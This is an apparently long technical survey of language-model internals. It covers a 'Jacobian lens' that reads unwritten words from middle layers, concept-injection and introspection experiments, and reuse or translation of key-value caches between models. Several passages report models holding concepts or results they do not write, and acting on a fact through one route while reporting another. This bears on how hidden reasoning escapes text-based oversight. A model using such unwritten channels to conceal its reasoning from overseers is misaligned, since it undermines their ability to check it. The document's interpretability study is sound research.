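$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The fraction describes how the residual vector at the final layer and position $t'$ responds to a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, where $t'$ is $t$ or a later position. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over positions and 1,000 texts. $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. The lens takes a vector from the middle of the model and produces a ranked list of words that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

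The averaging matters because a vector might lead to the word "orange" in one text for reasons specific to that text. The lens picks out vectors that make the word more likely across many texts, even if the model is about to write something else.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream. The J-space consists of all vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the residual stream. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its contents were meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. In earlier layers the lens mostly returned noise, and in later layers it mostly returned the word the model was about to write.

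The J-space is part of the residual stream, not the cache, but a word in it at one token can affect the cached keys and values that later tokens use.

### Thinking of oranges while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at several layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranked just below it. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared at that point, followed by "seven" at higher layers. Neither number was in the prompt or the copied text.

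The model could also do two such tasks during one sentence, but its arithmetic got worse. The answer to the arithmetic problem reached the top five words somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only hidden task, and in 72% when the model also had to think about a concept. The two tasks rarely shared a token. When the word for one was among the top ten, the word for the other was too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. When the model had to think about two concepts instead, they shared tokens about as often as expected by chance.

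These experiments show that a model can have a word or a result in mind without writing it. They are weaker evidence that the model keeps it in mind, because the instruction stays in the cache and the model can think of "orange" again at each token. Mentioning citrus fruits without an instruction to think about them was also nearly as effective.

The evidence for control comes mainly from prompts that steer the model away from the concept. The concept appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task than when the prompt merely mentioned it. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly helped. People told not to think of a white bear similarly tend to think of one. In a test with 40 concepts, the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the same model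 before it was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. The researchers tentatively interpret these words as the model registering its own failure, but they could also be a response to the instruction itself.

### Changing the word in the middle of a thought

A word could appear in the J-space without the model using it. To test whether the model uses such words, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word for another. Suppose a residual vector has a component of 3 along the direction for "spider" and 0.5 along the one for "ant". The swap changes the "spider" component to 0.5 and the "ant" component to 3, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

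The model normally answers 8 when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. After the swap to "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unwritten middle step like this one, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect at lower layers than swapping the answer, so the swap to "ant" did not work simply by also inserting the answer 6.

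The J-space affects this kind of reasoning much more than its share of the representation would suggest. The researchers estimated, without using the lens, how the model represents each middle step, then split that estimate into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented that swap from altering the J-space at later layers.

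Swaps worked less well in a broader test, in which the same word had to serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent that the model gives. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer. For countries, 42 of 48 swaps worked, but none did for numbers until the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Models may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that the lens doesn't pick up. This makes the lens less suitable for finding a secret number than a secret country.

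The study's closest example of a secret choice is a planned rhyme. The model had to add a second line to "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of that line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" to "light", the line ended with "morning light". The word before the rhyme had also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the unwritten rhyme was already affecting the model's other choices. However, the researchers applied the swap at every token, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model stored the rhyme once or worked it out again as it wrote.

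They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell to nearly zero. The model still judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

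The model also used some information that didn't need to be in the J-space. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model can therefore act on a fact through one route and report it through another, which is another reason to be cautious about tests that rely on a model's answers.

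### Is the J-space a better candidate than the cache?

The J-space resembles working memory in some ways that the cache does not. It has a small capacity, the model uses its contents for reasoning, and new material quickly replaces old. Gurnee and colleagues measured this with lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were among the top 25 at any point, counting every layer from 38% to 92% of the way up the model. At a single layer, only one or two were. When a list switched from animals to colours, colours dominated after a single word.

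These figures are less comparable to the human limit of about four chunks than they look. They depend on the researchers' cutoff, which was the top 25 words. When the list came from one category, nearly all 80 words were present after the model had read only the first few, because the lens was registering a general idea such as "animals" rather than 80 remembered items. A word that drops out of the J-space is also still in the cache, where the model can find it again, while a person who loses a word from working memory may not get it back.

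The researchers describe several other differences from a brain's workspace:

- Loops between brain regions can keep a thought going for as long as it is needed, whereas a transformer has to write something once it runs out of layers.
- Because a transformer can look up earlier internal states without loss, the J-space doesn't have to keep information going, and its contents may change more abruptly from one token to the next than a person's thoughts do.
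- The J-space, at least as the lens measures it, is made of words, while people can also hold images and planned movements in mind.
- It exists before a model is trained to act as an assistant with a consistent point of view. In people, conscious thought and a sense of self are much harder to separate.

The second difference matters most here. The J-space starts empty at each new token, and whatever appears there later in the pass comes from the model's weights, the new token or the cache. The J-space fits the "working" part of working memory better than the cache does, but it relies on the cache to keep information from earlier tokens. Together they resemble the system described by theories in which a narrow focus of attention selects from a larger store of available material.

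The lens can only find concepts that have a single-token name, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". It lists words without showing how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense to a reader. The true workspace, if there is one, may be larger than the lens shows or organised differently.

### Asking a model about an earlier state

If the cache carries unwritten content from one token to the next, a model might be able to answer questions about that content later. Researchers test this with concept injection, which adds a concept that isn't in the text to the model's internal state. To inject the concept "bread", for example, they ask the model to talk about bread, record its residual stream, and subtract the average for other words. They then add the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model processes an unrelated text.

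In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude Opus 4.1 that a researcher might inject thoughts and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, the model detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But the injection continued while the model answered, so this experiment doesn't test access to an earlier state.

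In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" before the forced reply, the model more often claimed that the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the same vector after the reply did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with what it had been about to say, rather than only judging whether the word fits the text.

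The cache makes this possible. If researchers inject the vector at layer 20, it changes the keys and values for those tokens in the layers above, and these stay in the cache after the injection stops. Later tokens can still attend to them, although the text contains no sign of the injection. Rebuilding the cache from the text would remove the vector's effect.

Gurnee and colleagues identified some of the attention heads that carry such traces. They disabled the 1% of heads in the J-space's layers that were best at copying its contents between tokens. The model then reported an injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate.

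### A trace in the first turn

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, separated past from present more strictly. They injected a concept vector into the middle third of the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but only while the software built the cache for a fixed first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Because the text was the same with and without the injection, any difference in the answer had to come through the cache.

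At first the injection made almost no difference. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also explained how a transformer's cache could carry information about earlier states and summarized Lindsey's results, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. For factual questions with obvious answers, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the injection did not simply make the model say "yes" more often. For questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed by up to 25.8 points, which suggests that injections also affect answers the model is unsure about.

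The model's middle layers contained a much clearer signal than its answers. The researchers converted each layer's vectors directly into word scores, without the correction the Jacobian lens makes. With the explanatory prompt, "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the model to deny having unusual abilities, but they did not test this.

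They also checked whether the cache preserved which of nine concepts they had injected. The model had to pick a number from a list in shuffled order, so a mere urge to say the injected word wouldn't help. The measure was mutual information:

$$I = H(\text{concept}) - H(\text{concept} \mid \text{response})$$

$H$ is the uncertainty in bits, which for nine equally likely concepts is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. A response could remove anywhere from none of this uncertainty, if it were random, to all of it, if it were perfect. With the best of 24 prompts, the responses read from a late layer removed 1.66 bits, about as much as narrowing nine options down to three. "Programming" was almost always identifiable and "death" was identifiable in 89% of cases, but "cats" and "bread" never were.

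The effect of the prompt is hard to explain. A vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient gave better results than an accurate explanation of the injection. With the vague question, meaningless filler text helped more than the explanation did. On Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Prompts can evidently hide or reveal this ability, so a model that fails one version of such a test may pass another.

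### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it was. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers at the best layer, but named the right concept in no more than 14% at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer, but they were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words.

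Their most relevant experiment for the cache stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to answer. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or upper layers. The trace in the cache was enough for Qwen to report that something had happened, but naming the concept depended partly on the injection still pushing it towards the word. The timing of the guesses also supports this, since wrong ones came about 12 words into the answer and correct ones came later, up to about 43 words in.

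Some of the detections may not be real. With one setting, the injection also led Qwen to say in 29% of cases that it felt as if it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think there is a real effect at some layers.

On this view, the nine-concept result shows that the injected information survives in the cache, but not that the model recognises it as something that happened to its own state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and their data support it. With the prompt that made the concept easiest to identify, the model's yes-or-no answers were at chance. They also cite Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a matching change to the text.

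The forced-word experiment is less open to this objection. Lindsey injected either "bread" or a random concept, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were more likely to accept the reply as their own when the injected concept was "bread", which matched the forced word. A general sense that something was wrong could not produce that difference. These models may be able to check a word against an earlier internal state even when they couldn't name the word unprompted, just as people often recognise a name they can't recall.

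## Why can one model not simply read another's cache?

A model can use another model's cache only if its own queries match the stored keys and its own layers can use the stored values. Training determines both, so two models can be incompatible even when they have the same shape and give the same answer to every prompt. Models derived from the same trained model are usually similar enough that passing one's cache to another without conversion works at least partly. But this direct reuse can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it, and so far researchers have had to test each pair to find out which.

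### What has to match

| Property | What goes wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Tokenization | If one model treats "flies" as one token and the other as two, every later entry is in the wrong position |
| Number of layers | Some layers have no entries to read, or some entries have no layer to read them |
| Number and size of key-value heads | The stored vectors do not fit the second model's queries |
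| Position encoding | The second model misjudges how far back each token is |
| Learned coordinates | The vectors fit, but their numbers mean something else |

An engineer can look up everything in this table except the learned coordinates. The architecture sets how many numbers a key contains, but what each number represents depends on the trained weights.

### Identical behaviour, incompatible caches

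A key affects the model only through its dot product with a query. If $R$ is a rotation, applying it to every query and every key in an attention head leaves all their dot products unchanged, because rotations preserve lengths and angles:

$$(qR)\cdot(kR) = q\cdot k$$

An engineer can build such a model by multiplying the matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ by $R$. The attention weights stay the same, so the new model responds to every prompt exactly as the original does, but its cache contains different numbers.

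Suppose a head has the query (1, 0) and two stored keys, (2, 0) and (0, 2). A rotation of 90 degrees turns the query into (0, 1) and the keys into (0, 2) and (−2, 0).

| Query | Keys | Score of item 1 | Score of item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1, 0) | Original (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Rotated (0, 1) | Rotated (0, 2) and (−2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Rotated (0, 1) | Original (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |

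After division by $\sqrt{2}$ and the softmax, each model gives item 1 a weight of 0.80 when it uses its own cache. When the rotated model uses the original's cache, it gives the 0.80 to item 2 instead. The software would report no error, because the vectors have the right size. Two models can therefore behave identically and have caches of the same shape, yet still be unable to read each other's caches correctly.

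The same argument applies to values. An attention layer adds up the weighted values and multiplies the sum by an output matrix, $W_o$. If the model stores rotated values, the output matrix can undo the rotation:

$$\Big(\sum_{j} a_{tj}\,v_j R\Big)\big(R^{\top}W_o\big) = \Big(\sum_{j} a_{tj}\,v_j\Big)W_o$$

$R^{\top}$ is the reverse rotation. Where the original stores the value (10, 0), the rotated model stores (0, 10), and its output matrix turns this back into (10, 0). If the rotated model receives the original's (10, 0) instead, its output matrix turns that into (0, −10).

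Bento and Seabra (2026) used this freedom in *GaugeQuant*. They trained rotations for the values and for part of the feed-forward layers, because rounding loses less information in some coordinates than in others. Without rounding, the two rotated models predicted text as well as unrotated models with the same training, to the two decimal places reported.

Doubling all of a model's keys and halving all its queries, like rotating both, leaves its attention scores unchanged. More generally, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that in ordinary attention any invertible matrix can transform the keys, provided that the queries undergo a matching change. They point out that this also affects KeyDiff, an eviction method that compares keys by the angle between them. KeyDiff could delete different tokens in two models that otherwise behave identically.

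### What rotary position encoding permits

Most current models use rotary encoding, which rules out most of these changes of coordinates. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. A change of coordinates has to give the same result whether it is applied before or after these rotations, and one that mixes numbers from different pairs generally does not.

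*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) explains that, within each pair, the model can still rotate the query and key together and can scale the key up and the query down by the same factor. The 90-degree example above is a rotation within one pair, so rotary encoding allows it.

Rotary encoding limits how a key's coordinates can change without affecting the layer's behaviour. A key of 128 numbers is split into 64 pairs, each with one angle and one scale that can be chosen freely, which gives 128 free choices. Without rotary encoding there would be 128 × 128 = 16,384, as there are for values, which don't use it. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that these changes, together with reordering the heads, are the only ones that leave this kind of attention layer's behaviour intact. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is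 a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), query heads that share a set of keys and values under grouped-query attention must also share its coordinates, so the choices are made once per group. Some models restrict their keys further, for example by normalising them, but this doesn't affect the values.

Little in training makes separate models use the same coordinates. Each model starts from random weights, and training rewards good predictions, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Training usually also penalises large weights, but Bento and Seabra note that this penalty rules out only some rescalings and is the same for every rotation. Fine-tuning is different because it starts from weights that already have coordinates, and nothing in the process favours rotating them.

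### Models of different sizes with the same cache shape

Some models of different sizes have caches of the same shape. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B both have 36 layers, and Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B both have 28. All four have 8 key-value heads per layer, of 128 numbers each. In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) had one model in each pair process a multiple-choice question and the other model answer it from the first model's cache. Guessing would score about 25% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and slightly more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question.

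| Model answering | Cache from | ARC-Challenge, own cache | ARC-Challenge, other's cache | MMLU-Pro, own cache | MMLU-Pro, other's cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 83.5% | 41.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 91.2% | 39.2% | 44.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 52.7% | 24.4% | 18.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 73.9% | 23.7% | 29.1% | 11.4% |

The smaller pair's results fit the coordinate argument. The larger pair's are more surprising, because the 4B model could use most of what the 8B model had stored. In the reverse direction, the 8B model used the 4B model's cache to score 54.6% on OpenBookQA, another science test where guessing scores 25%. Khare describes every combination except 8B to 4B as close to chance, which understates this result.

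The two larger models probably share some of their coordinates. When Khare averaged their caches in equal parts, the 4B model's score on OpenBookQA rose from 78.0% to 86.6%, slightly above the 8B model's 85.0%. If their coordinates were unrelated, the average should have been mostly noise. That seems to have happened with the smaller pair, where an equal mix lowered the 1.7B model's score on ARC-Challenge from 73.9% to 33.8%. Khare doesn't explain what in the models' training made the difference, or why reuse worked so much better in one direction.

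These scores may also overstate how well the 4B model can search another model's cache. The cache covered the whole question and all the answer options, so the 8B model could already have worked out the answer, and the 4B model would only have had to read it out.

### Fine-tuned variants of one model

In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied eight pairs of models. The two models in each pair came from the same foundation model. The less capable one processed a document, and the more capable one answered questions from the resulting cache. The more capable model usually did better than the other would have done alone, but much worse than with its own cache. On HotpotQA, where each question combines facts from several passages, accuracy fell by more than half for most pairs.

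Most layers could use the other model's entries without a large drop in score. When Liu and colleagues reused those entries in one layer at a time and recomputed the rest, the score fell by more than 10% for only about 11% of layers. These layers differed between pairs of models but changed little from one text to another.

But recomputing only the sensitive layers doesn't work well. Whenever the second model skips layers, it has to use the first model's residual vectors as input to the next layer it recomputes, including any differences from the vectors it would have produced itself. In one pair, layers 16 to 18, 20 and 25 to 27 were sensitive. Recomputing just those meant using the first model's vectors three times, and the final error was much larger than when the second model recomputed everything from layer 16 to layer 27. Recomputing one continuous block made prefill 1.7 to 3.1 times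 as fast as processing the whole text again, with little loss of quality. Finding the right block took three hours on one GPU for a model with 32 layers, and engineers have to repeat the search for every pair of models.

An ordinary LoRA adapter changes how the model processes the whole text, so its cache differs from the base model's. The serving software vLLM therefore normally includes the adapter's identity in the label of each stored block to prevent models from sharing entries by mistake. *Activated LoRA* (2025) instead leaves the keys and values of the existing text exactly as the base model computes them and applies the adapter only to what follows. The base model and all such adapters can then use each other's entries for the existing text, and *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes how to lift vLLM's restriction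 for these adapters.

An activated adapter can save a lot of computation. With 10,000 tokens already in the cache and 100 new ones, it needs roughly 10,000 × 100 = 1 million comparisons before producing its first token, while an ordinary adapter needs about 10,100², or 102 million. But an activated adapter can't influence how the model processed the earlier text, which could matter for behaviours like those Loos and Eberle studied, where much of the effect of fine-tuning was in the cache.

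### After a model update

Companies often train a model further and release it as a new version with the same architecture and size. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) tested four such updates by giving the new version the old version's cache. The text contained many pairs of words, and the model had to return the word paired with a given one. The last column of the table shows how many of the new version's correct answers became wrong when it used the old cache instead of its own.

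| Update | Own cache, 2,000 tokens | Old cache, 2,000 tokens | Own cache, 32,000 tokens | Old cache, 32,000 tokens | Correct answers lost at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 86.5% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 100% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 92.2% | 96.4% | 25.5% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 76.0% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

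The old cache helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 overall, probably because the old version was better at this task, scoring 55.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, the old cache corrected 24 wrong answers but made 13 of the 49 right ones wrong. Qwen did worst, even though the researchers had aligned the two versions' position rotations.

Tao and colleagues conclude that models with stronger retrieval keep their correct answers more reliably. This fits the table, but four updates are too few to separate the effect of retrieval ability from those of size, architecture or how much the additional training changed the weights. They also suggest, more cautiously, that successive versions have a "partially shared coordinate system", which would explain why the new versions could read so much of the old caches.

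Only the update to Flash-0731 was tested on ordinary question answering. Scores hardly changed on two sets of questions. On the other two sets, which require combining facts from several passages, scores fell from 69.3 to 66.3 and from 61.7 to 54.7. About one point of each drop probably came from saving and reloading the cache, because scores also fell by about that much when the new version reloaded its own cache.

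Some of the drop in score came from differences in wording. When asked which of two bands was still together, the new version answered "Switchfoot" with its own cache and "Switchfoot is still together" with the old version's, and the scoring penalised the extra words. Other answers changed in substance. When asked where Thomas E. Noell's father died, the model answered Washington, D.C. with its own cache and St. Louis with the old one. The text connects Washington with the father and St. Louis with the son, so the old cache led the model to confuse the two people.

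Small mismatches can also build up from layer to layer. When Tao and colleagues replaced the cache of layer 37 alone, its attention output changed by 0.019 in relative squared error. When they left that layer's cache alone but gave the layer the residual vectors produced by earlier layers reading the old cache, the output changed by 0.473. Restoring the right cache only in the last few layers therefore may not restore the answer.

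How much this matters depends on the task. Tao and colleagues measured how much the new version's next-word predictions differed between the caches, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (completely different). For the word pairs, the difference rose from 2.9 at 512 tokens to 30.6 at 32,000. When the model continued ordinary documents, the difference stayed between 3.0 and 3.7, perhaps because nearby words and grammar are often enough to predict the next word. A developer who tested reuse only on ordinary prose could easily miss the problem.

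### Similar caches, different answers

The researchers who studied questions about updated facts, such as a duration that changes from 12 to 18 hours, also swapped caches between related models. In the table, accuracy is the share of 240 questions about current values that received a complete, correct answer. Similarity is the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same tokens. A base version is the model before it is trained as an assistant.

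| Model answering | Cache from | Own cache | Other's cache | Key similarity | Value similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Its base version | 84.2% | 76.2% | 0.921 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-4B | Its base version | 83.3% | 84.6% | 0.915 | 0.816 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Its base version | 85.8% | 33.8% | 0.670 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | 72.5% | 82.9% | 0.829 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | 72.5% | 75.8% | 0.829 | 0.767 |

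Gemma's caches were the least similar and its accuracy fell the most, but otherwise similarity predicted changes in accuracy poorly. Similarity was higher for Qwen3-8B, which lost 8 percentage points, than for Qwen3.8-27B, which gained 10. Part of Gemma's loss was also due to formatting, since it would have scored 65.0% if Zhou and colleagues had accepted correct quantities that lacked the required format.

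Qwen3-8B produced the same first token with both caches for all 240 questions, but 29 of its complete answers differed. Most of the correct answers it lost involved updates that depended on the unit in the earlier record. In 15 of those cases it gave the outdated quantity, compared with one when it used its own cache.

Qwen3.8-27B gained 27 correct answers with Qwen3.6-27B's cache, 25 of them on questions where it had otherwise answered "UNKNOWN" instead of giving a value. The later record in these questions was about something else, so the earlier value was still current. The gain disappeared when the researchers masked the earlier record, so it seems to have depended on how Qwen3.6-27B had stored that record.

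A borrowed cache can also change whether a model follows instructions. Qwen3-4B-Base mostly produced invalid output with its own cache, but its score rose from 6.2% to 67.5% with the assistant version's cache. The same change lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 72.9% to 3.3%. Tao and colleagues found a similar improvement in the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which restated the question and scored zero on the word pairs with its own cache but scored 91% at 2,000 tokens with the assistant version's. The cached text included an instruction to return only the requested word, so the cache seems to have contained the assistant version's interpretation of that instruction as well as the pairs.

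A model can therefore probably read part of the cache of another model with the same ancestor, but the entries may differ from those it would have computed itself. Even if both models use the same coordinates, the other model may have stored a different conclusion or a different idea of what the user wants. Among the methods described here, only Activated LoRA guarantees that the entries for the shared text match, because the same weights process that text.

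### What happens to a saved cache

Han and colleagues classify a cache that someone keeps and reuses in later sessions as long-term memory, but these results limit how well it can serve that purpose. For example, DeepSeek released Flash-0731 about three months after the version it replaced. An operator with a library of saved caches would then have had to keep the old model running, test whether the new model could use the caches, convert them, or rebuild them.

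Testing is worthwhile mainly for long texts. In Tao and colleagues' measurements, the old cache let the new version start answering about five times as fast when the typical text was 14,300 tokens long. With texts of about 1,700 tokens, loading the cache usually took longer than recomputing it.

Any language model can read the same text by dividing it into its own tokens and computing a cache with its own number of layers and coordinates. But an operator who has only the text can't recover anything that existed only in the old cache, such as the trace of an injected concept. To move a cartridge to an incompatible model without converting it, an engineer would have to train a new one from the original documents.

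Recomputing a cache from the text also doesn't recover what the old model had inferred, because the new model processes the text with different weights and may store different information. Developers usually want an update to change how the model interprets text, but the new interpretation is not always better, as Qwen3.8-27B's needless "UNKNOWN" answers show.

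## Can a cache be translated for another model?

Engineers can convert one model's cache into vectors that another model can use, sometimes with little loss. Between two Qwen3 models, a simple linear map preserved about 98% of the receiving model's accuracy on short tests. Other pairs lost far more accuracy, and even this pair did badly when the answer depended on one detail in a long text. Trained translators often score higher, but they can improve a model's answers without passing on anything from the other model, so a high score doesn't by itself show that information was transferred.

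### What a translation has to achieve

Suppose one model, the sender, has processed a text, and another, the receiver, has to continue from it. A translator is a function $f$ that turns the sender's cache $C_S$ into a cache for the receiver. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, judge it by whether the receiver does as well with the translated cache as with its own cache, $C_R$:

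$$m\big(R(x;\, f(C_S(x)))\big) \approx m\big(R(x;\, C_R(x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $R$ is the receiver and $m$ is its score on a task. The numbers in the translated cache can differ from those in the receiver's own cache, as long as the receiver answers equally well with either.

The receiver could also read the text, which takes longer but loses no information, or the sender could write it a message. When a small model hands over to a larger one, the small model could instead finish the job itself.

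In these handoffs, the receiver could have processed the same text itself. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes a more general case, in which the two models have different inputs and the receiver combines the sender's translated cache with its own input. Translation then becomes a form of communication, because the cache may contain information that is missing from the receiver's input.

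### A linear map for each head

Heo and colleagues ran both models on the same 500 web texts of 1,024 tokens each and recorded their caches. For each layer of the receiver, they picked the sender layers that best predicted its keys and values. They removed the rotary position encoding from the sender's keys so that the map would not depend on position, then applied the receiver's encoding after translation.

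They then fitted a separate matrix for the keys and for the values of every head in the receiver. Let each row of $X$ hold the sender's numbers for one token, and the same row of $Y$ the receiver's numbers for that token. Ridge regression chooses the matrix $W$ that makes $XW$ close to $Y$ while penalising large weights:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \; \lVert XW - Y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

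$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda = 0.01$ sets the strength of the penalty. One formula gives the solution, with no gradual training.

The 90-degree rotation that made two identically behaving models unable to read each other's caches is an easy case. The original model's keys were (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the rotated model's were (0, 2) and (−2, 0). Leaving out the constant term that the full method adds, the formula gives:

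$$W^* = \frac{1}{4.01}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.998 \\ -0.998 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This turns (2, 0) into (0, 1.995), almost exactly the key the rotated model would have stored. Two separately trained models differ by more than a rotation, so we have to measure how well a linear map works between them.

In translation from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B, the sender's best single layer accounted for 56% of the variance in the receiver's keys and 32% in its values. Eight sender layers together accounted for 79% of the variance in the keys. The table shows how much of its accuracy the receiver kept. The average covers five tests, and the adjusted average counts only accuracy above what guessing would achieve.

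| Sender to receiver | Average retained | Adjusted for guessing | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B to 32B | 87.5% | 80.7% | 95.2% | 68.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | 76.2% | 65.9% | 93.3% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 72.8% | 62.9% | 94.4% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | 44.2% | 14.7% | 68.0% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 41.6% | 11.1% | 58.7% | 1.6% |

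The adjustment matters because a model that normally scores 60% on four-option questions would "retain" 42% of its accuracy by guessing. The last two pairs had therefore lost nearly all their accuracy above chance. Most pairs did much better on HellaSwag than on GSM8K. A rough idea of the text may be enough to pick a plausible ending, while a math problem requires the exact numbers.

For the two failed pairs, Heo and colleagues replaced each matrix with a small neural network. HellaSwag retention rose from 68.0% to 92.3% for one pair and from 58.7% to 95.5% for the other, so the sender's cache contained the information but a linear map could not convert it. They compared the two methods only on HellaSwag, and these pairs may still fail at mathematics, as the Llama pair did despite doing well on HellaSwag.

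In all six pairs, the two models came from the same family and had the same number and size of key-value heads. Matching shapes did not guarantee success, as Khare also found with unconverted caches.

### Merging two caches

Another approach keeps the receiver's own cache and adds to it. In the method that Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, call C2C, both models process the same text. The software matches up their tokens, then pairs their layers starting from the top. At each paired layer, a trained network called a fuser takes both caches and computes a change to the receiver's:

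$$C^{\text{fused}}_n = C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\, C^{S}_{g(n)}\big)$$

$C_n$ is the receiver's cache at layer $n$, and $g(n)$ is the matching sender layer. A trained switch at each layer turns the change on or off. Fu and colleagues trained the fusers on 500,000 general question-and-answer examples to improve predictions of the answers, and kept both models' weights fixed.

The main experiments used very small models. The table shows average scores on four multiple-choice tests, with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender unless another source is given.

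| What the receiver had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own cache | 37.0% |
| Its own cache, after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 41.5% |
| A written message from the sender | 42.6% |
| A fused cache, with a copy of itself as the sender | 46.4% |
| A fused cache from the sender | 48.0% |
| Only the sender's converted cache | 20.7% |

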